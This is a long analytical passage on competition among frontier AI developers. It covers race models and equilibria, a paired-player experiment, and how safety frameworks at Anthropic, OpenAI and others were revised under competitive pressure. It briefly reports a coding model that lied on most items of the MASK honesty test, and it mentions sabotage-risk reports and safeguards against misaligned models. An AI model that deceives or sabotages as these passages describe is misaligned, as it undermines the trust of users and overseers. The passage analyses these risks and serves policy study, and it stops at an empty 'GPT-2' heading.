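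The same agents can also speed up capabilities work, and may speed it up more than safety work. The developer in the earlier example builds a new model every 12 months and needs six months to understand it. Suppose agents become able to do 90% of the capabilities work and half of the safety work ten times as fast as people can, while the rest takes as long as before. A new model would then take about 2.3 months (1.1 for the agents' share and 1.2 for the rest), and understanding it would take 3.3 months. Safety research would be almost twice as fast, but the developer would replace each model before understanding it.

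These percentages are assumptions, and the result would reverse if capabilities research proved harder to automate than safety research. But agents do best when they can check their progress against a benchmark. Capabilities research has plenty of these, while nobody has one for whether a future model will act against its developers. The developer in the example could catch up on safety by moving people from capabilities to the safety work that agents can't do, which would also delay its next model.

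## What race models and experiments say about one developer's restraint

A developer that delays its next model for safety has to guess how its rivals will respond. They might slow down too, carry on as before, or speed up to take its place. Researchers can't rerun the AI race with a more cautious OpenAI or Anthropic, so they have built mathematical models of it and paid volunteers to play simplified versions. Most of the models look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could gain by changing only its own.

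### Trading safety for speed

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely, whatever precautions the losers took.

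A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε × s × e/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and its victory would now be more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

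s = μ / (e × n)

If this value is greater than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases. It rises with μ, because when teams differ greatly in skill, a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to a case with maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2.

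| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities raises the risk because a leader that sees a rival close behind will drop precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and they are less likely to win against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

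The paper doesn't cover a team that commits itself to complete safety whatever its rivals do, but the result can be worked out from its rules. Suppose there are two teams that know nobody's capability, and μ and e both equal 1. In equilibrium each chooses s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If one team commits itself to s = 1, the other can win more easily, so it raises its own safety to about 0.82, and the risk falls to 12%. The committed team wins only a third of the time instead of half, but it is better off because its victories are now safe. With five teams, the same commitment lowers the risk only from 80% to about 75%, because the other four go on racing each other.

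Restraint by one team can therefore work well against a single rival but badly against several. The rival also has to believe that the team will keep its promise, even though the team would gain by breaking it once the rival has relaxed.

### Three developers and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculated what restraint would achieve among three frontier developers. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses a constant share for capabilities research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

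The developers share the danger, because a catastrophe at any of them wipes out all three. The danger grows with a model's capability and with the speed of progress, and it shrinks as safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds. The developers also compete for a commercial prize, and finishing early improves a developer's chance of winning it. A developer that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance, instead of one in three.

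A developer that cuts its research loses less time than one might expect. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research goes twice as fast with four times the computing power. At a constant share, research capacity therefore doubles every year. If a developer that spends 50% of its computing power on capabilities research gets through the takeoff period in 18 months, one that spends x% needs T months, where:

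2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

For a share of 25%, the square root is 1.414 and the bracket is 1.828, so the right-hand side is 3.586, or 2 to the power 1.842. Multiplying 1.842 by 12 gives 22.1 months. Halving the research share adds only about four months, because the slower developer does more of its research later, when it has more chips. A delay of years would require cutting capabilities research almost to nothing.

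| Scenario | Share for capabilities research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One developer slows alone | 0.06%; rivals 35% | 69 months; rivals about 20 | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the table maximizes the three developers' combined profit and ignores everyone else's losses. Developers acting separately don't choose it because each bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and each risks losing the prize by waiting. Gan measures danger by a running total, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the usual mathematical constant. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it lowers H by at least 0.083. Under a common rule, no developer loses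 its place by waiting, and a reduction of 0.0025 is enough.

A developer that slows alone achieves 27% of the reduction in the probability of catastrophe that the common rule would, and little of this comes from its influence on rivals. H is 1.39 when all three race and 0.06 under the common rule. If the rivals ignored the restrained developer, H would be the average of 1.39, 1.39 and 0.06, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 61% because one of three sources of danger had almost disappeared. The rivals' slowdown lowers it by only another four points, to 57%. If the prize were smaller compared with what every surviving developer keeps anyway, rivals would respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

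Gan's results are more favorable to shared safety methods. If every developer's safety research became 25% more productive, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace. Developers would respond to the lower danger by racing faster, so the probability would fall only to 66%, about three-quarters of the full reduction. The White House accord, which sets no limit on speed, would likewise reduce danger in the model without slowing anyone down. If all developers published their capability findings at once, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, since nobody could get ahead. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals.

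### How far to trust the numbers

The inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates from data about real developers. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capabilities research, then adjusted the strength of competition until developers in the model would choose to spend that much. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, and how much difference a rule could then make, but it can't show that competition makes real companies race this hard.

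If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but the benefit shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the probability is below about 11.8%, no strength of competition can account for developers spending half their computing power on research, because impatience and indifference to other companies' losses would already push them above half. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates are not for a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous, but they are close enough to the 11.8% threshold to matter.

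The fit also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, and the median forecasts Gan cites for its length range from 9 to 18 months. If the strength of competition is unchanged, developers race even harder in such a short takeoff, and a common rule still slows them far more than they would slow down separately. The conclusion could be overturned if developers learned nothing about safety during a delay. Slowing down would then only expose them to danger for longer, and even a common rule would not slow them.

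### Helping a careful developer, and adding another

If restraint would make a developer fall behind, a government could help it stay in front. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and split it between safety and performance. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. With a large enough subsidy, one developer can get so far ahead that it can put most of its effort into safety without losing its lead, and the risk of disaster falls towards zero. A small subsidy can raise the risk, since the recipient may spend it on going faster before its lead is secure.

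Jensen and colleagues also compared developers that differ in how safety-conscious they are, meaning how hard they think safety is to achieve. Subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually reduces the risk, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more so often increases it. This weakens the argument that the most careful company should lead, because the argument depends on a wide gap between that company and its rivals. Anthropic's grade from the Future of Life Institute is only slightly higher than OpenAI's, though the grades measure conduct rather than beliefs.

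The number of developers matters too. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that when more firms share the same resources, they devote a larger share to speed and a smaller share to safety. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", as Dziuda put it in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. For Gan's racing developers, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four.

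These results count against founding another frontier developer to make the industry safer, as Anthropic's founders did, unless the newcomer behaves very differently from the rest. The Chicago model allows for that exception, because if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. This agrees with the two-team case of the 2013 model and is more hopeful than Gan's result. Under the Chicago model, companies could also have an innocent reason to ask for regulation, since a rule for everyone relieves each of them of the pressure to keep up.

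Economists disagree even about how the number of developers affects their caution. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) found that additional players reduce recklessness. In its model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium, so a cautious developer's greater concern wouldn't change them. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that competition can make firms release AI too early, but can also make them wait to learn from a rival's experience.

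### When rivals can slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model of two firms that can each permanently stop development. When the danger is high enough, each wants to stop if the other does, but neither wants to stop first. If a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a long delay, both may race until disaster, and they certainly will if each thinks the other is very unlikely ever to stop. Faster detection makes it safer to stop first, but it can also tempt a firm to wait for its rival to stop.

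*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate, g, which is a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible once the leading model gets ahead of safety. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. The outcome depends on λ, the constant level of danger that would be as costly to the firms as the danger they actually face by racing:

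- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain a safe pace together.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Between them, the result depends on what each firm expects of the other. In an example with λ = 0.9, a leader whose rival never slows down earns about 1.5% less by slowing down and then racing again than by racing throughout. If the rival responds by slowing down too, the leader's first step leads to permanent safety, which both firms prefer. One firm's restraint can therefore start a joint slowdown, but only if its rival is ready to join.

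Faster safety research widens the range of conditions in which firms can hold development to the pace of safety work, while secrecy narrows it. If a firm races in secret for L months while its rival keeps to that pace, it builds a lead of L × (1 − g) months of full-speed work, where g is the rival's speed as a fraction of full speed. With g = 0.5, six months of secrecy gives it a three-month lead. This is a good argument for embedded evaluators, who could reveal what a developer is building before it releases anything.

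It also seems to contradict Armstrong's 2013 finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once, so a team that learns a rival is close can respond only by cutting precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose continuously, and a firm has less reason to speed up if it knows its rival will see. Real developers choose many times, which makes the case for openness stronger. Jensen and colleagues cite another model in which revealing capabilities reduces risk, except in a fierce race where a team can almost guarantee a win by cutting corners.

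### An experiment with paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired online volunteers who each played a technology company. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round onward, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, but could then lose everything. The probability of that loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

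The 90% version was a severe dilemma. Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7. But one player could take the whole prize from a Safe opponent by choosing Unsafe just once, at a 10% risk of losing it.

The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general taste for risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

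They then looked for other patterns and found that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds were also about 34% higher for each step a player was behind. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the researchers stopped accounting for each player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the relationship was reversed, with lower odds for players who were further behind. In the type of analysis they had planned in advance, neither the opponent's last move nor the player's position was quite significant. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence.

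The link with the opponent's behaviour is more convincing, and it works in both directions. Players were more likely to play Safe if they had just seen their opponent do so, which gives some hope that restraint can spread. But players could not talk, make binding promises or agree on a rule, and an Unsafe winner risked only their own earnings. Frontier developers have far more at stake, and their mistakes could harm everyone.

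### What the models leave out

In all these models, a developer can influence its rivals only through the contest or the shared danger. It can't attract their best researchers by being careful, win customers who trust it, or embarrass a competitor into copying its tests. Fernández Domingos and Han say their game omits reputation, among other things. Gan fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety, and Fudenberg and Koh assume safety knowledge grows at the same rate whatever the firms do, so a leader in those models can't improve anyone's safety research by publishing its own.

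Amodei's race to the top depends on exactly these influences. The models therefore can't refute it, though they do show what it has to overcome. One way to see how much is to add a reward for safety to the 2013 model. Suppose recruits, customers and investors give back a fraction, b, of the speed that precautions cost. Cutting safety then gains a team less, and when nobody knows anyone's capability the equilibrium becomes:

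s = μ / (e × n × (1 − b))

With five teams and μ and e both equal to 1, safety is 0.2 without rewards, 0.4 if rewards make up for half the lost speed, and complete only if they make up for 80%. In a race this crowded and hostile, a developer would need recruits and customers whose support made up for almost five months of a six-month delay.

Safety could also improve if rivals copied a better safety method. Gan's figures suggest that they would keep most of the benefit even if they then raced faster. But talented recruits also speed up a careful developer, and none of these models measures whether that extra speed outweighs the good done by the developer's example.

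## Whether written safety commitments survive competition

A developer's restraint influences its rivals only if they expect it to last. Developers have tried to provide that assurance mainly through safety frameworks, which set out what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. But each developer writes its own framework and can rewrite it when its commitments become hard to keep.

### How a framework works

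A complete if-then commitment has four parts, and Anthropic's rules on biological and chemical weapons have all of them. The capability threshold is a model that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make and use such a weapon. The test is the evidence Anthropic gathers about whether a model can do that, from quick questions to laboratory trials. The required safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous conversations and security controls that make the model's weights harder to steal. The consequence of missing safeguards, under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, was that the company could deploy a model only if it was well short of the threshold.

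Safeguards are required only if the test shows that a model may have reached the threshold, and tests often give no clear answer. Explaining its latest rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge. It could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution.

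The evidence on automated AI research was thinner. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its best model could not easily do the work of its junior researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, because most of the company's tests had become too easy for its models.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

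In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. It allowed a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor moving so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy before publishing a second version in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) lists the lapses it found, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It thought these lapses posed minimal risk. The new version extended the interval between full tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It also broadened the exception that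 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards in response to competitors. GovAI explains that Anthropic could now do so if another developer was merely on track to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, though it would then press the US government to regulate.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its next security standard, ASL-3, so that the standard no longer required the company to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It began applying the standard that same month. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that a few dishonest employees would hardly affect that danger.

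Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. It removed its earlier public statement that it would not "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. It also moved protection against theft by hostile states from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. In the version now in force (2026), Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept the safeguards it already had.

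In return, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering released models and some unreleased ones and explaining why it had decided to go ahead. It also added a roadmap of safety goals and promised to grade itself on them publicly, though it said the goals were not "hard commitments". Other new promises depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic then made four smaller revisions, the last in July 2026. That one changed the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic can meet if automation doubles the rate of AI progress. In the policy's example, better algorithms and more computing power normally make training 9 times as effective each year. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, making training 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective. Under the revision, the threshold is not met if AI only keeps overall progress steady while other sources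 of progress slow down.

METR later thought that the models of 15 July, one week after that revision, might already have crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how close the judgement was. Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

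On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in an amended share filing that it had now met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models. Zinner found no separate announcement. The policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive records of critical AI development, systematic tests of models' behaviour, and risk reports with outside review. Anthropic had also planned an internal system that would outperform outside bounty hunters at finding jailbreaks, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this system in October, almost three months early. None of these measures requires the company to slow down.

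### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argues similarly in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, which means it gave up the promise before competition forced it to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

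Anthropic also blamed ambiguous tests and slow government action. No company could provide some of the safeguards it might later need on its own, since the research organisation RAND judged protection against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but preferred to restructure the policy openly.

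Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a more troubling reason. He said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because any other finding might require a ruinous slowdown. He did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But the same pressure arises under any framework in which developers run the tests themselves and a bad result would hurt them. Developers do not always give in to it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its coming Astra model, one day after the company reached that conclusion.

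Critics saw the rewrite as a broken promise. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the earlier commitments when making important decisions. Tegmark told Axios that Anthropic was the most striking case of a company giving in to its incentives because its people "always talk such a big game about safety". Gallagher recalled a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that such policies would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

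In October, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the change in a list of accusations against Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei replied that the change was necessary for flexibility and pointed to other decisions that had cost the company money.

GovAI's researchers first reacted badly to Anthropic's rewrite, but came to see it as better than keeping a promise to pause that the company wouldn't follow. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and the exception had always made the promise conditional. But they added that many people had understood it as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them. Their defence makes the company look more honest in 2026 but less honest before then. Recruits who joined because of the promise had a weaker assurance than they might have thought.

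### Competitor clauses

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) added a clause that allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

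Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". This comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards.

Other developers qualify their commitments in different ways. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind presents some safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too. Meta's framework of February 2025 bases its threshold on whether a model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe, so an ability that a rival's model already provides may not count. xAI's framework of August 2025 allows the company to weigh benefits against dangers, so it could release a model that helps hackers if the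 model would help defenders more.

A clause like OpenAI's is reasonable for one company. Suppose two developers have models that could help terrorists, and that the chance of an attack is 1% if both use strong safeguards, 10% if only one does, and 11% if neither does. Once one developer has dropped its safeguards, the other developer's safeguards reduce the risk by only one percentage point, but they still annoy its customers and cost it sales. That developer might do more good by spending the money on something else.

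But if both developers follow this reasoning, neither has a strong reason to restore its safeguards, and the risk stays at 11% instead of 1%, even though each can correctly say that it adds only one percentage point. Because outsiders can't easily see how good a rival's safeguards are, a developer may also wrongly believe its rival has become careless, use the clause to loosen its own rules, and give the rival a real reason to do the same. Anthropic's 2024 clause was especially vulnerable to this mistake, since a forecast about a rival was enough to trigger it.

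OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer slows the decline in safeguards but doesn't set a minimum. If every company promises only to be a little more careful than the least careful one, the least careful company determines how safe the rest have to be, even if it never published a safety framework.

Anthropic's current competitor commitments work in the opposite direction. It starts from modest safeguards and promises more in three situations:

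- If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if it must.
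- If a competitor introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These promises, particularly the last one, could support a race to the top. But they require no delay when a competitor is both close behind and careless, which is the situation people worry about most in a race. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to the company.

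### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

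The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion. This counts against the race-to-the-top view, because companies could improve greatly by copying each other and mostly hadn't. The gap was widest in governance, where the best available practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. The median score for having a senior risk officer was zero, even though appointing one would barely slow a developer down.

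These scores measure what companies promised, and the researchers caution that companies may act differently in practice. The scores also depend more on whether a commitment was present than on how good it was. A company could therefore score higher by promising to pause than by admitting that it probably wouldn't.

### Whether companies keep their promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including promises to test models before release, protect their weights and report their limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues at Stanford compared these commitments with the public disclosures of 16 signatories. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, while the average was slightly above half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.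 The study could credit only what companies made public, so a zero doesn't prove that a company's weights were easy to steal, but a promise does little to reassure the public if outsiders can't check it.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 were easier to check in one respect, because signatories had to publish a framework by February 2025. Ten of the original sixteen had done so by the end of 2025. Mistral, Samsung, IBM and China's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, were among the six that had not. xAI met the deadline with a draft that Gallagher describes as largely placeholders, and published a fuller version six months late.

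Signatories had also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's competitor clause both fit badly with that promise, although the companies can reply that they choose the thresholds.

Publishing a framework is also easier than following it. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, describes three disputes:

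- **OpenAI** classed GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable at hacking, which critics said should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods.
- **Google** released an updated Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Its framework requires new evaluations after a material improvement. Google first pointed to its evaluation of the older model, then said that it had done additional ones.
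- **xAI** set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the rule did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%.

The Midas Project campaigns on these issues, and some of the companies' explanations may be right. But in each case, the company that wanted to release the model also decided what its own rule meant.

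### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

One commitment seemed more precise. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, on learning to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team assigned to this work, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month *Fortune* magazine reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to receiving its 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

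That August, Altman said that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This is a different promise, because it could include work that OpenAI would have had to do anyway, such as making today's chatbot refuse harmful requests.

OpenAI's original pledge of 20% was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total computing power had doubled every six months, it would have been 16 times as large two years later, and the promised amount would have been only 1.25% of it. The pledge also had no schedule, no definition of what counted and no outside auditor, so it offered little protection to a research team that had to compete with a fast-growing product for the same chips.

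### Which way the promises have changed

The table lists the main changes in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks since October 2024. It omits changes that could be seen as either strengthening or weakening the commitments, such as Anthropic's move from fixed tests to an overall argument that a model is safely below a threshold.

| Revision | Weaker | Stronger | Nearby event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Longer interval between tests; broader exception for careless rivals | Threshold for speeding up AI research; outside expert input | Anthropic had found lapses in its testing |
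| Anthropic, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Threshold for helping state weapons programmes | None obvious |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Competitor clause; persuasion no longer tracked | Covers misaligned models used inside the company | OpenAI released its o3 model the next day |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard excludes sophisticated insiders | None | Anthropic first applied the standard that month |
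| Anthropic, February 2026 | No promise to pause, to protect models from hostile states, or to make a safety case for models that can do junior researchers' work | Risk reports; roadmap; matching rivals' better safeguards | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that threshold was getting harder to rule out |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | None | Its trust can request outside review | None obvious |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Narrower research threshold; fewer staff see full risk reports | Must disclose redactions | A week before the 15 July date |

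That makes eleven changes for the worse and nine for the better. But the totals depend on how finely one divides the revisions, and they count every change equally, even though dropping the promise to pause matters more than disclosing redactions. The kind of change is more informative than the totals. In 2026 Anthropic mostly removed obligations to act and added obligations to report. Reports don't delay a model, though they can help outsiders press for action.

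OpenAI's revision was also mixed. The blog essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises its clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but finds that OpenAI defined its required level of assurance too vaguely to commit itself to much. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion. Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction that September by adding harmful manipulation to its framework, so rivals don't always follow when one company weakens its commitments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets new legal requirements, also includes harmful manipulation.

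The timing of revisions is only weak evidence that companies loosen their rules in response to a rival's release, because releases are so frequent that a revision will usually fall near one. If rivals together made 20 notable releases a year at random times, there would be a 78% chance of at least one within two weeks of any given date. Kaplan's remark about competitors is better evidence of their influence.

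It is more telling that Anthropic repeatedly changed a rule when the rule was about to become demanding, as it did with insider security in May 2025 and automated research in February and July 2026. Commercial pressure would produce that pattern, but so would learning, because people often notice that a rule is badly written only when they have to apply it. Two weeks before the February rewrite, Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, which partly overlapped with the safety case that the rewrite stopped requiring. Internal records of who asked for each change, and why, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

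New laws require companies to have safety frameworks, but they may also have weakened the commitments in them, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. Just before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document, which Gallagher considers much thinner than the policy the company kept voluntary.

New evidence of danger may still lead to a stronger rule. In October 2026, three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic announced plans for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company thought policies for stopping dangerous releases might also need to address the pace of development. The framework would restore part of what Anthropic removed in February if it required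 the company to slow down at a specified point, whatever its competitors were doing.

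## Decisions that cost money or hurt rivals

A company can rewrite a safety framework at almost no cost, so its product and contract decisions may reveal more about what it wants. The most useful of these are costly signals, acts that show a commitment is sincere because an insincere actor would not benefit from performing them.

The economist Michael Spence developed the idea of signalling in the 1970s to explain why employers might value a degree even if students learned nothing useful from it. If able students find studying easier, a long enough degree will put off everyone else. An AI company's signal works a little differently, because a careful developer and a careless one may lose the same amount by withholding a model, but the careful one also values the safety it gets in return.

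Suppose an act costs a developer c. The developer expects the act to bring in r through publicity, recruits and customers, and h through any harm to its rivals. It values the safety itself at v. A developer that cares only about money will act if r + h is greater than c, and one that also cares about safety will act if r + h + v is greater than c. The two behave differently only when:

r + h < c < r + h + v

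If withholding a model costs $500 million in sales and brings publicity worth $100 million, a developer that withholds it must value the extra safety at $400 million or more. But if the delay also keeps rivals from copying the model, a benefit worth $450 million, a developer with no interest in safety would do the same. A decision that hurts rivals is therefore weaker evidence of sincere concern for safety, even when it is expensive.

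A decision should be judged by what the developer expected when making it, which outsiders rarely know. They can still ask what the developer gave up, whom it harmed, what it gained, and which view would have predicted its choice. The strategy view predicts that companies will make a sacrifice only when it benefits them. On the race-to-the-top view, a leader should sometimes accept a loss, and its rivals should follow its example. The restraint view implies that companies will give up sales or contracts before they slow down.

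### GPT-2

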